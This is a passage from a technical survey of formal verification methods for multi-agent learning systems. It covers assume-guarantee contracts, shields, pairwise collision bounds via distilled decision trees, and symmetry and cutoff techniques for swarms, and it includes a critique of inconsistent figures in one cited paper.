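Feng and colleagues demonstrate this on the controller that sometimes fails to send a warning, with the requirement that the device avoids failure with probability at least 0.98. None of the first sequences has a warning before a shutdown, so every sequence with a shutdown looks harmful. L* therefore produces the assumption "the controller never sends a shutdown". This would be enough if it held with probability 0.8, but the controller always sends a shutdown eventually. The counterexample is a warning followed by a shutdown, which is harmless. L* then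 produces the assumption "the warning comes before the shutdown", which also needs to hold with probability 0.8, and for this controller it holds with exactly that probability. This is the assumption the researchers had written by hand.

If the requirement is 0.99 instead, the procedure finds a real violation, because the device fails with probability 0.02 when only 0.01 is allowed.

The procedure can get stuck because step 1 checks one sequence at a time. Two sequences may each be harmless, but a scheduler that switches between them depending on chance events in M₂ may cause too many failures. A suitable assumption may not exist. When L* runs out of new candidates, the tool reports lower and upper bounds on the probability that the system meets its requirement.

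On the consensus protocol with three processes, R = 3 and K = 20, the tool found a 14-state assumption to replace a component that has 38,193 states. This took 864 seconds, about seven times as long as the proof with handwritten assumptions. In every case study where the full check finished, the lower bound matched the exact probability, but Feng and colleagues had chosen case studies that suited the rule. The method also slows down as M₂ grows. In a client-server model, going from six clients to eight raised the time from 20.5 seconds to 1,366 seconds, although the assumption grew only from seven states to nine.

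In *Learning-based Formal Synthesis of Cooperative Multi-agent Systems*, Dai, Benini and colleagues (2017) adapted L* to generate an assumption for each robot in a team and tested their framework on three real robots, which followed finite automata. To use this method on a trained network, someone would first have to build a finite model of what the network does in each situation, which is possible only if that agent's own part of the system is small enough.

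The model checker tests every candidate assumption, so the proof does not depend on where the candidates come from. A language model could therefore propose them instead of L*, and a bad proposal would waste time but could not produce a false proof. Letting a language model write the team's requirement would be riskier, because if the requirement were wrong, the model checker would prove the wrong property. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) sets out a broader research agenda for using foundation models in testing, verification and run-time assurance.

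### Contracts for parts of a network's input

Another approach is to look for situations in which a network behaves predictably and write a contract only for those. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) describes how to find them. A clustering algorithm groups nearby inputs that have the same correct output. Each group defines a region with a centre and a radius, and a solver tries to prove that the network gives that output everywhere in the region.

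The reported results are for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that tells an aircraft whether and how sharply to turn. It uses 45 networks with 300 hidden neurons each. Starting from about 2.7 million inputs with known correct advice, the method proved 177 input regions safe. In 125 of them the network always gives the right advice, and in the other 52 it never gives one particular kind of wrong advice.

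A proof about the rest of the system can then use these contracts as assumptions. In Păsăreanu and colleagues' example of a car, the contract for the brakes guarantees that the car stops within three seconds if the network reports a red light. The contract for the network guarantees the right label for any image in a proved region. Together, they imply that the car stops at a red light if the camera image falls in a proved region. The car needs a run-time monitor to detect images outside the proved regions and switch to a safe fallback.

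These contracts come from step-wise checks, so they cover single decisions. For ACAS Xu, they establish which advice a network gives, but not that two aircraft following that advice will stay apart. Proving they will would also require a model of how both aircraft move.

### Training agents to meet a contract

Instead of searching for promises that a trained agent happens to keep, a designer can choose the promises before training. Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, do this for teams whose members have different abilities. In their main example, a king, a knight and a rook move through a maze as they would in chess. They have to press coloured plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne. The method works as follows:

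1. **Describe the task.** An automaton records which events must happen and in what order. In the maze, it contains two alternative routes to the throne.
2. **Separate repeated events.** The yellow plate has to be pressed twice on one route. At first only the knight can reach it, by jumping over walls. Later the rook has to press it while the knight holds down the blue plate. The method treats these as different events, so different agents can be responsible for them.
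3. **Split the automaton.** Each event gets a small automaton with three states: the event may be needed later, it is possible now, or it is no longer needed. Klukas and Neary prove that these small automata together reproduce the original task exactly, provided that the task has a single end point that remains reachable throughout.
4. **Write the contracts.** Each contract covers one event and sets a time limit, a required probability of success and a rule for choosing the next event.
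5. **Assign the agents.** An optimiser chooses an agent for each event and sets the required probabilities. It looks for the combination that reaches the team's target with the least improvement over what the agents can already do.
6. **Train and repeat.** The agents that fall furthest short of their contracts train further. The method then measures their success rates again and returns to step 5.

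The optimiser can change the plan when an agent performs poorly. After about 940,000 training steps in the maze, the king almost never pressed the first yellow plate and reached the throne in only 55% of attempts, so the optimiser switched to the other route. It later assigned two of the plates on that route to the knight. By the end, the estimated success rates for the chosen events were all between 0.98 and 1.

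This approach avoids the joint state space during training because a policy for one event depends only on its own agent and the shared environment. In the notation used earlier, that gives at most e × k states instead of e × kⁿ. A designer can also replace one agent without retraining the others, as long as the new agent meets the same contract.

The saving depends on idle agents not interfering. Only one event is in progress at a time, and every agent not involved in it follows an idle policy that affects neither the environment nor the active agent. This is easy in the maze, because several pieces can share a cell and an idle piece stays where it is. At the crossing, taking turns would rule out collisions, but a robot that became idle on the crossing would interfere by blocking the other. The method therefore excludes many joint failures by design instead of checking for them. Klukas and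 Neary list concurrent work and interfering idle agents as problems for future research.

They also compared the method with three baselines on three benchmarks: two button-pressing tasks and a shared kitchen. Over five training seeds per benchmark, their teams succeeded in 100% of the final evaluation runs. In a separate timing test with three seeds, the baselines took about 7 to 11 times as long to train. But the baselines trained neural networks, while the new method used tabular Q-learning, which stores a value for each state and action in a table. The test also stopped after a fixed amount of experience, whether or not the agents had learned the task. The timing results therefore don't show how much of the speed-up came from the contracts.

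The success rates are estimated from test runs, not proven. If a plan has six consecutive events and each succeeds with probability at least 0.99 from every possible starting state, the plan succeeds with probability at least 0.99⁶, or about 0.94. But Klukas and Neary estimated each probability from 128 runs with sampled starting states. Even if all 128 runs succeed, a true success rate of 0.97 remains plausible, and at that rate the plan would succeed with probability of only about 0.83. The rate from the worst starting state could be lower still. For policies stored as tables on small grids, a model checker could probably compute these worst-case probabilities exactly, which would replace the estimates with guarantees about the model.

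### When each agent's guarantee is the other's assumption

In *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes*, Kalagarla, Low and colleagues (2024) compute policies for two agents from a known model, without training. Each agent has its own mission, such as reaching a goal while avoiding an obstacle, and the pair also earns a shared reward. Each agent must complete its mission with at least a given probability, such as 0.9, and assumes that the other will do the same.

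The safety proof isn't circular, because it doesn't use either assumption. The agents move independently, and each mission concerns only one agent's behaviour, so each policy completes its mission with the required probability whatever the other agent does. If each mission fails with probability at most 0.1, the probability that at least one fails is at most 0.2.

The assumptions matter only for the reward. Agent 1 plans for the behaviour of agent 2 that would reduce the reward most, but considers only behaviour that completes agent 2's mission often enough. The resulting plan is less pessimistic than one that prepares for every possible behaviour, and it still guarantees a minimum reward.

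| Grid | Variables in the joint problem | Variables when split | Time, joint | Time, split | Share of the best reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 512,000 | 4,609 | 111 s | 2.2 s | 97.9% |
| 6 × 6 | 2,916,000 | 11,665 | 52 min | 11.5 s | 98.2% |
| 8 × 8 | 10,240,000 | 23,041 | 9.5 hours | 57 s | 98.6% |

In Kalagarla and colleagues' experiments, the split reduced the reward by only about 2%, but it can't guarantee that the agents never collide, because neither agent's own mission covers collisions. The agents earned 2 points per step in different cells and 1 point in the same cell, so they had an incentive to keep apart but were not required to.

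### How a shield works

A shield enforces an agent's guarantee by restricting its actions. To build one, a tool starts with all the states that meet the safety requirement. It removes every state where no available action is certain to keep the system in the set, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. In the remaining states, the shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the system in the set. The network chooses among the allowed actions, so it can keep learning without invalidating the guarantee.

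A shield's guarantee depends on the model of the environment. A standard shield treats any outcome with positive probability as possible, so if slipping wheels can always cause a collision, however rarely, no such shield exists. When one does exist, its guarantee holds with certainty in the model. This simplifies assume-guarantee proofs because, as Feng and colleagues note, an assumption that holds with probability 1 needs no linear program, and ordinary model checking is enough.

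A central shield looks at the joint state and restricts the joint action. Local shields restrict each agent separately, so the agents don't have to coordinate their choices while they run. When both robots at the crossing are approaching, the options are:

| Shield | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | May enter unless robot 2 enters too | May enter unless robot 1 enters too | Safe, and either can go first |
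| Local, without promises | Must wait | Must wait | Safe, but nobody ever crosses |
| Local, with robot 2 promising to wait until robot 1 is done | May enter or wait | Must wait | Safe, and robot 1 can go first |

Without promises, each robot must allow for the other entering, so entering is never safe. A promise from robot 2 means robot 1 no longer has to allow for this, and robot 2's shield enforces the promise.

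### Central and regional shields

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) presents a central shield and notes that the computation needed to build one grows exponentially with the number of agents. As an alternative, it proposes factored shields, each responsible for one part of the state space. When an agent moves to another part, a different shield takes over. If a shield detects an unsafe action, it substitutes a safe default, such as staying put.

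According to *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), neighbouring shields don't share information, so they can reject safe moves across the border between their regions, and agents get stuck there. The paper proposes letting shields merge and split as agents meet and part. However, these shields look only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they can't guarantee safety indefinitely.

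### Local shields in a fixed order

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, build local shields one after another, much like the chain of proofs in the previous section. Each agent may assume only the guarantees of agents earlier in the order.

In the first test, each car in a line must keep a safe distance from the one in front. A car can't guarantee this alone, because a collision from behind would disable it and leave it unable to keep its distance. The rearmost car has no car behind it, so its shield needs no assumptions. The next car's shield can then assume that the rearmost car won't hit it, and so on up the line.

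For three cars, two of them controlled by agents, building a central shield was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. With a much smaller range of distances, the central shield took 78 minutes to build and the local shields took 3 seconds. Because every controlled car faces the same task, one shield, built in 6.5 seconds, was enough for a line of ten cars.

Brorholt and colleagues scored performance by adding up the distances between cars over 100 seconds, so a lower score is better. The shielded cars, trained one after another, scored 26,435. The best policy from MAPPO, a widely used multi-agent learning algorithm, had no shield and scored 16,854, which is 36% lower, by driving very close to the car in front and risking a crash. Most MAPPO policies did much worse because of penalties for unsafe distances. The gap therefore reflects the benefit of risky driving as well as differences between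 the learning methods, and doesn't measure how much the shield alone worsens the score.

In a chemical plant with ten connected production units, the agents had to keep tanks from overflowing or running dry while buying as little material as possible. The shielded agents' lowest cost was 172, compared with 291 for MAPPO without a shield. Their cost was probably lower partly because the shields made it possible to train the agents one at a time, which is an easier learning problem. Building the local shields took less than a second.

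A designer still has to find the guarantees, which Brorholt and colleagues call "an art". They wrote theirs by hand. In the plant, for example, the requirement is only that the last two units never run dry. One of them can't ensure this alone, so the researchers made every unit guarantee that it won't run dry.

### Promises that depend on each other

Some teams have no natural order because the agents need promises from each other. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) certify all the promises at once in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They first check that the promises together imply the team's safety requirement. A tool then looks for a suitable set of joint states. In each of these states, it must be able to give each agent its own list of allowed actions so that every combination of allowed actions keeps the team in the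 set and breaks no promise.

Induction over time steps removes the circularity, as in the previous section's argument about a first violation, so a team that starts in the set stays there at every step.

In one test, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through to a goal. Until it reaches the goal, the runner must always have a way back. If the other agents might leave their plates, the runner can't safely go through any door and never reaches the goal. Once they guarantee that they will stay, the runner's shield can allow it through the doors.

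Safe promises can still lead to poor performance, so the method tries many candidate sets in advance and keeps every one it can certify. For the cars, it certified 22 of 12,001 candidates. For a cooperative food-collecting task, it certified 390 of 4,097. During training, a selection algorithm tries different certified sets and favours those that yield the most reward. It switches only between episodes, so a single certified set applies throughout each episode.

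Adalat and colleagues tested the method in six environments. In three, the safety requirement allowed no ordinary local shields. Where such shields existed, agents using the new shields earned more reward and came closer to the performance of a centrally controlled team with a shield.

The agents don't need to communicate while they run, provided that each can work out its allowed actions from what it observes. But the tool has to examine the joint states beforehand, together with an automaton for each promise, so the state explosion returns when it builds the shields. The standard test environments had only two or three learning agents each. The reported training times, about an hour or less per run, exclude the time needed to find and certify the promises.

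## Can a team be checked two agents at a time?

For failures that involve only two agents, such as collisions, a tool can check each pair separately and add up the probabilities. The sum is an upper bound on the probability that any two agents in the team collide, but only if each pair's probability is right, which depends on how the rest of the team behaves around that pair. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) tries this on drones that had learned to send each other messages. Its bound for seven drones was close to the simulation result, but much of the method relies on estimates, and some of the published figures contradict each other.

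### Replacing each network with a tree

In the test task, three, five or seven drones have 200 steps to capture three fixed targets on a 20 × 20 grid. In each step, a drone stays put or moves one cell, and it sends one of 128 possible messages to all drones within a distance of eight. The networks carry memory from one step to the next, so a tool can't simply query them state by state the way COOL-MC does.

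Farooq and Iqbal instead replaced each network with a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions that ends in an action. Training a simpler model to copy a network is known as distillation. The method has four steps:

1. Compute up to 50 features of each drone's situation, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones in range.
2. Record 100,000 decisions made by the networks in 1,000 simulated episodes, and fit a tree for each drone to these decisions.
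3. Translate the trees into PRISM's modelling language.
4. Build a model for each pair of drones, compute the probability of a collision in each model, and add up the results.

For five drones, each tree had about 1,800 questions. On 20,000 new decisions, the trees agreed with the networks 97.9% of the time. Trees that used only the raw observations, without the extra features, agreed 78.2% of the time.

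PRISM needs a finite model, so the translation uses only whole numbers. For example, it replaces the test of whether the target is within 3.5 cells with a test of whether the squared distance is at most 12, which is equivalent on a grid. The model also allows for the tree's errors in copying the network. At the end of each path through the tree, the drone usually takes the tree's action but sometimes takes another at random, with a probability based on how often the network's action differed from the tree's there.

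Discrete messages make this translation easier. Farooq and Iqbal also tested two types of network whose messages are lists of real numbers, and had to sort those messages into 128 groups. Teams using these networks were about as good at the task, but their trees agreed with the networks only about 85% of the time, and verification took around three hours instead of 52 minutes.

### Adding up the pairs

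The last step uses the union bound:

P(any collision) ≤ sum over all pairs of P(this pair collides)

Five drones form 10 pairs and seven form 21. The bound holds even if collisions between different pairs are related.

A pair's model can't leave out the other drones, because their positions and messages affect what the pair does. Including their trees would bring back the full joint model. Farooq and Iqbal therefore replaced the other drones with random processes fitted to 1,000 further simulated runs. The fit classifies a drone's situation only roughly, by region of the grid (16 options), number of neighbours (four levels) and distance (three levels). In each situation, the modelled drone makes each move as often as was observed in the runs.

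With five drones, 16 of 18 properties met their requirements, including all five safety properties. The table shows these five and the two properties that failed. The last column comes from 10,000 simulated episodes with the original networks.

| Property, five drones | Requirement | Trees | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
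| Drones always keep their distance | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Deadlock | at most 2% | 0.8% | not given |
| Team always stays connected | at least 90% | 94.3% | not given |
| All targets captured within 200 steps | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Drones take on different roles | at least 75% | 68.8% | not given |

Verification took 52 minutes for five drones and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven. The collision bounds for the other two team sizes were also close to the results of other methods:

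| Drones | Pairs | Sum over pairs | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.10%, from a joint model |
| 7 | 21 | 0.41% | 0.38%, from simulation |

The result for three drones is the better test of the method, because a joint model has no fitted neighbours or sampling error. For seven drones, an estimate of 0.38% from 10,000 episodes would have a margin of error of about 0.12 percentage points, so the true collision probability could be higher than the supposed upper bound.

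### What is proved and what is estimated

The union bound is proved, but the pair probabilities that go into it are not. They depend on how well the fitted processes represent the other drones and how well the trees represent the networks.

Farooq and Iqbal had a median of only 87 observations for each situation in the neighbour model. If a drone makes some dangerous move 1% of the time in a given situation, there is a 42% chance that the move won't appear in 87 observations. The model may also lose coordination between drones. Two neighbours that always turn in opposite directions could turn the same way in the model if it draws their moves separately. An assume-guarantee proof would avoid both problems by using only assumptions that the other drones provably satisfy.

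Aviation engineers also fit models of how other aircraft behave. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), the current US models come from nine months of radar data. Air traffic control can make two aircraft's paths depend on each other, so models of controlled traffic generate both paths together. Engineers use these models to estimate risk in simulation and then test the real system in flight.

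For the step from tree to network, Farooq and Iqbal do prove a bound. Until the tree and the network first choose different actions, they produce the same run. If they disagree on a fraction ε of decisions, the probability that they differ at some point in H steps is at most H × ε. The network's probability of failure is therefore at most

tree's probability of failure + H × ε.

With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, the second term is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no information about the collision probability, as they acknowledge. The term also counts only one drone's disagreements, but any of the five may be the first to differ from its tree, which raises the term to 21. Guaranteeing the 1% collision limit this way would require the five trees to match the networks on about 99.9993% of decisions.

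A high agreement rate can also hide the most serious errors. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes a task in which one policy differs from the best policy in a single step per run and earns nothing, while another differs in every step but one and earns almost the full reward. The paper's distillation method, VIPER, therefore gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would lose more reward, whereas Farooq and Iqbal count every disagreement equally.

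Only 7% of the disagreements occurred when another drone was within two cells, and they suggest that this is why the safety results carry over to the networks. But they don't report how often drones are that close. If drones are within two cells of each other in only 2% of decisions, the trees are less reliable near a collision than elsewhere.

The main evidence that the results carry over to the networks is therefore the simulation of the networks. For all six properties that Farooq and Iqbal compared, the trees did slightly worse than the networks, so the verified figures were slightly cautious. Farooq and Iqbal describe the safety differences as within the 95% confidence intervals, but all six differences are larger than the margins they report, so the trees and networks do behave differently. The safety differences are still small. For keeping a safe distance, for example, the difference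 is 0.6 points and the margin is 0.29.

### Figures that don't add up

Farooq and Iqbal wrongly conclude that the result for seven drones would be well below the 1% limit even after allowing for errors in the neighbour model. They allow an error of 0.08 points for each of the 21 pairs, or 1.68 points in total. Adding this to 0.41% gives 2.09%, more than twice the limit.

Fitting the neighbour model to half as much data changed the whole team's collision probability by 0.08 points, so that figure isn't a measured error for one pair either. This test can't detect errors from describing situations too coarsely, because both fits use the same description. Changing the number of grid regions tests for these errors better, and it changed the result by less than 0.05 points. The number of situations is also unclear, because the paper gives 48 but 16 × 4 × 3 = 192.

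The reported running times and model sizes don't match the formulas given for them:

| Drones | Reported time | Time from the formula | Reported states | Pairs × 160,000 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 min | 92 min | 142,000 | 480,000 |
| 5 | 52 min | 404 min | 1.28 million | 1.6 million |
| 7 | 226 min | 1,073 min | 9.87 million | 3.36 million |

Farooq and Iqbal give the time for N drones as 3.8 × N^2.9 minutes. The exponent is about right, but the formula's times are roughly five to eight times too long. They also say that the number of states grows roughly as N^3.7. In their table it grows roughly as N^5 and nearly triples with each additional drone, which looks more like exponential growth.

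The reported size of each pair's model is about 160,000 states, which is the number of ways to place two drones on the grid (400 × 400). The drones can start anywhere, so the model would have about that many states before either drone moved. The figure therefore can't account for changes in the clock, the messages or the captured targets, which are all supposed to be part of the state.

Two of the property results are also hard to reconcile with their definitions:

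- The team passed the requirement to capture at least three targets with probability 70% or more, but captured all targets within 200 steps with probability only 43.8%. There are only three targets and every episode ends after 200 steps at the latest, so these should be the same event.
- The team reportedly stays connected throughout 94.3% of episodes. But two drones placed at random are within range of each other with probability of only about 0.34. A given drone in a team of five therefore starts out of range of all the others at least 0.66⁴, or 19%, of the time. The team can't be connected throughout more than 81% of episodes.

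The definitions in the PRISM models may differ from the published ones. Farooq and Iqbal planned to release their code, which should show what the tool checked.

The 1% limit on collisions has a doubtful source too. Farooq and Iqbal attribute it to an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The circular's current edition, *Pilots’ Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022), advises pilots on how to spot and avoid other aircraft and contains no such limit. Real aviation is far safer than one collision in 100 missions. Small private and recreational aircraft in the US have about one mid-air collision per 4 million flight hours, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*.

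### What happens with more drones

Ten drones form 45 pairs. If each pair collides with probability 0.03%, the bound is 45 × 0.03% = 1.35%, which is above the limit even though each pair looks safe.

Farooq and Iqbal think the bound becomes too pessimistic, but much of the increase may be real. The sum equals the average number of pairs that collide per episode. It overstates the probability of a collision only when several pairs collide in the same episode. If the 45 pairs collided independently, the true probability would be 1.34%, almost the same as the bound. If all the pairs always collided in the same episodes, it would be 0.03%. The pair probabilities are the same in both cases, so finding out which case is closer to the truth requires models with at least three drones.

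The risk per pair may also change with the size of the team. In the reported results, it averaged 0.04% with three drones, 0.03% with five and 0.02% with seven. If it stayed at the seven-drone level, the bound would be about 0.9% for ten drones and 3.7% for twenty. Farooq and Iqbal suggest checking larger teams by verifying clusters of nearby drones jointly and then combining the clusters.

### Failures that need a third agent

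Some failures can't be predicted from pairs at all, even if every pair's behaviour is known exactly. Suppose three robots share a lift that can carry only two. In each of the teams below, the four outcomes are equally likely:

| Team | Who enters the lift | Probability of overload |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nobody, or 1 and 2, or 1 and 3, or 2 and 3 | 0 |
| B | Only 1, or only 2, or only 3, or all three | 1/4 |

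Any pair of robots behaves the same way in both teams. Both enter with probability 1/4, neither enters with probability 1/4, and each enters without the other with probability 1/4. A pairwise check therefore can't distinguish a team that never overloads the lift from one that overloads it a quarter of the time.

The requirement that the drones stay connected has the same problem. Two drones that are out of range of each other may still be connected through a third, so whether the team is connected depends on more than any one pair.

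A third agent can also cause a collision between two others. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports a search for failures in a prototype of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. When two aircraft approach each other, they exchange messages so that one climbs and the other descends. With three aircraft, one may receive conflicting messages from the other two. Normally it stays level and the others fly above or below it. But in some simulated encounters, all three received conflicting messages and none got out of the way. Two then came within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

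This failure is very rare, and the developers already knew about it. The near-collision involves only two aircraft, so a pairwise property can describe it, but a simulation with only two aircraft could never produce it. The drone models include the rest of the team, but they would reveal such a failure only if the fitted neighbours reproduced the conflicting messages.

Even a proof for two vehicles may not extend to three. *Composition of Safety Constraints For Fixed-Wing Collision Avoidance Amidst Limited Communications* (2019) gives an example in which a method that guarantees safety for two fixed-wing drones can't be used directly to keep three apart. Dong and colleagues proved that pairwise checks are enough, but only for the class of robots they studied.

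### Are the trees worth the trouble?

The trees add little to the check of the collision limit. Simulating the five networks directly gave a collision probability of 0.2%, with a margin of error of 0.09 points, well below 1%. The simulation included all the drones and needed no trees, fitted neighbours or union bound. Applying the tree results to the networks depends on this same simulation, so the trees can't make the result much more certain.

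In principle, a model checker has an advantage over simulation for very rare failures, because it can compute a tiny probability without waiting for the failure to happen. But the trees and networks differ by 0.1 points on collisions, and an error of that size would be far larger than a probability of one in a million.

The trees do help explain the drones' behaviour. Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting the parts of a tree that lead to risky actions. These parts have only 8 to 15 nodes. A tool can also recompute the probabilities for different starting positions without fitting new trees. However, the trees may copy the networks less accurately in situations that were rare in the original data.

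The case for verifying trees is stronger if the trees themselves control the agents, as Bastani and colleagues intended. They distilled a network that plays a simple version of Pong into a tree with 31 nodes. The tree played perfectly in tests, but a solver found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. The original network didn't make this mistake. After changing the tree's action in that situation, they proved that the tree never loses. The proof applies to the tree, so it would be of little use to someone who kept using the network.

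*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) trains single-agent trees directly, without a network, and verifies those. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, several trees achieved nearly the maximum score, but the tool couldn't verify any of them as safe for the full 200 steps, and it verified one for only 27. Some of these trees may still be safe, because the tool can raise false alarms. Further training on the situations that the tool flagged raised the average number of verified steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7.

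In a team, the trees also have to work with each other. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *MAVIPER* that trees fitted one at a time, with networks as partners, don't reliably learn to coordinate. Their method grows all the trees together and, for each one, takes into account what the others are likely to do. The resulting teams coordinated better in three test environments.

In the models, the drones' trees captured all the targets less often than the networks did (43.8% against 48.2%), but deploying the trees would remove the uncertain step from tree to network. A team of three also wouldn't need fitted neighbours or a union bound, because its joint model was small enough to check directly.

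## Can one proof cover any number of identical agents?

One proof can cover teams of every size if the agents are interchangeable and interact in simple enough ways. Researchers have produced such proofs for swarms of robots that run simple hand-written programs and for a toy game whose agents share a tiny trained network. No method can work for every system, and the existing ones become slow when each agent has many possible states.

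### Counting agents instead of tracking them

If agents are interchangeable, a tool needs to record only how many are in each local state. For n agents with k local states each, the number of joint states falls from kⁿ to

C(n + k − 1, k − 1),

which is the number of ways to divide n agents among k states. Twenty robots at the crossing then have C(22, 2) = 231 joint states instead of about 3.5 billion, and a thousand robots have 501,501. The number of successors shrinks too. When all twenty robots are approaching, only the number that enter matters. Exactly j robots enter with probability C(20, j)/2²⁰, so there are 21 successors instead of over a million.

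Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2006), in *Symmetry Reduction for Probabilistic Model Checking*, make this reduction by keeping one representative of each group of equivalent states and adding up the probabilities of moving to any member of a group. The smaller model gives the same answer as the full one for every PCTL property that stays the same when agents swap places. This includes "two robots have collided" but not "robot 7 has collided". To check the second, a tool can track robot 7 separately and count how many of the other nineteen are in each local state, which takes 3 × C(21, 2) = 630 states. *Chiefly Symmetric* (2012) applies this idea to processes competing for a lock in an operating system.

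Counting reduces the number of states most when there are many agents with few local states. The reduction is at most a factor of n!, the number of ways to order n agents. Five drones on a 20 × 20 grid have 400⁵, or about 10 trillion, combinations of positions. Counting reduces this to about 87 billion, which is still far too many. That is a factor of 117, close to the limit of 5! = 120.

### When agents are interchangeable

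Two agents are interchangeable if swapping their local states never changes how the team as a whole behaves. Copies of one network often meet this condition, but several things can break it or make it less useful:

| Difference between agents | Effect |
|---|---|
| Separately trained networks | The tool must count each group separately. Two groups of ten crossing robots have 66² = 4,356 joint states. |
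| An identity number in the network's input | Copies of the same network may behave differently, so the tool can't swap them. |
| Fixed neighbours, as at the philosophers' table | Rotating the whole table changes nothing, but swapping two agents may. Rotation saves at most a factor of n. |
| Different positions or memories | The agents remain interchangeable if these are part of the local state, but k can become huge. |
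| Separate training after deployment | The networks drift apart, and the agents stop being interchangeable. |

PRISM has an option for symmetry reduction, but it doesn't check that the agents are indistinguishable, and PRISM's *Symmetry Reduction* page warns of "unpredictable results" if they aren't. Someone who used the option on two separately trained networks could get a wrong probability with no error message.

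### Why no method works for every system

Even with counting, a tool has to check each team size separately, and a result for twenty robots does not cover twenty-one. Parameterised verification asks whether a property holds for every team size at once. At the crossing, the answer depends on the size when all robots act simultaneously. If m robots are approaching a free crossing, one gets onto it alone before any collision with probability m/(2ᵐ − 1). Multiplying these probabilities as the robots cross one by one gives the probability that nobody collides:

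| Robots | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a collision | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The requirement "collide with probability at most 0.5" therefore holds for two robots but fails for every larger team. If the robots move one at a time, the collision probability is 0 for a team of any size.

These answers come from reasoning about one particular system. Apt and Kozen showed in 1986 that no algorithm can answer the question for all systems, even when each agent has finitely many states. Agents can simulate a computer if each one stores one cell of its memory, so a team of n agents can run any program that needs at most n cells. If the bad state represents halting, a team of some size reaches it exactly when the program halts. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide whether every program halts.

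Researchers get round the problem by restricting the systems they consider or by accepting that the tool will sometimes give no answer.

### Cutoffs

A cutoff is a team size at which, if a property holds, it also holds for every larger team. Kouvaros and Lomuscio prove that, for one class of systems, the cutoff equals the number of agents that the property refers to. In these systems, a property about each agent on its own can be verified by checking a team of one, and a property about each pair by checking a team of two.

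The proof compares a team of k agents with a larger team, in both directions:

- Any run of the larger team becomes a run of the smaller one if the extra agents are ignored. Their moves turn into pauses.
- Any run of the smaller team becomes a run of the larger one if each extra agent copies agent 1, moving just after it.

The two teams can therefore do the same things, apart from pauses. The properties can't use the operator "in the next step" because it could reveal the pauses, and so the number of agents.

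Copying works only because the class is so restricted. All agents follow the same template. Either one agent moves alone or all take the same action together, and an agent's next state depends only on its own state and action. The crossing robots aren't in this class, because each one stays back if another is on the crossing. If they were, a second robot could always copy the first onto the crossing, so no rule could keep them apart.

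Kouvaros and Lomuscio tested the method on robots that move along separate tracks and stop when a noisy sensor shows that they have reached a goal region. They checked that whenever a robot has stopped, its own state is enough to infer that every other robot is in the goal region. This property refers to two robots, so the cutoff is two. The two-robot model had 201 states, and the tool proved the property for all team sizes in under 0.1 seconds. Checking 60 robots directly involved about 10⁵⁷ states and took over 14 minutes, even with decision diagrams. With 90 robots, the tool could not build the model within an hour.

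The class has no probabilities, and adding them makes cutoffs harder to find. In the crossing table, every extra robot changes the collision probability, so no team has the same probability as all larger ones. As of 2022, Lomuscio and Pirovano knew of no cutoff results for probabilistic systems.

### Merging the counts

In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano (2019) build one finite model that represents teams of every size, instead of looking for a cutoff. The model records the exact state of each agent named in the property, the state of the environment, and which local states are occupied by at least one other agent, but not how many agents occupy each one.

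Suppose the property concerns two named robots at the crossing, and the environment records whether the crossing is free. The abstract model then has at most 3 × 3 × 7 × 2 = 126 states, however many robots there are. The 7 is the number of non-empty sets of occupied states.

When one of the unnamed agents leaves a state, the model doesn't show whether any others remain there, so it includes both possibilities and lets the scheduler choose between them. The model is therefore an over-approximation, which means it contains every run that a real team could have and some that no real team could have.

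As in the proof of the assume-guarantee rules, averaging turns any scheduler of a real team into a scheduler of the abstract model, and the property has the same probability under both. If a failure has probability at most x under every scheduler of the abstract model, the same bound holds for every team that has more agents than the property mentions. The tool checks the smallest team directly.

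If the abstract model exceeds the bound, the result is inconclusive, because the excess may be a false alarm. Lomuscio and Pirovano therefore call the method a partial procedure. It always stops, and an answer of "true" or "false" is meant to be correct, but it may instead return "fail".

The crossing produces such a false alarm, even when the robots move one at a time:

1. An unnamed robot enters, and the crossing becomes occupied.
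2. It leaves, but the scheduler chooses the version in which another unnamed robot remains. The environment now records the crossing as free, although the model still has a robot on it.
3. Robot 1 enters.
4. The phantom robot leaves, which marks the crossing as free again.
5. Robot 2 enters and collides with robot 1.

The abstract model therefore gives a maximum collision probability of 1, although the true maximum is 0 for every team size. Distinguishing "one robot" from "several" would remove this false alarm but make the model larger.

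### Results for probabilistic swarms

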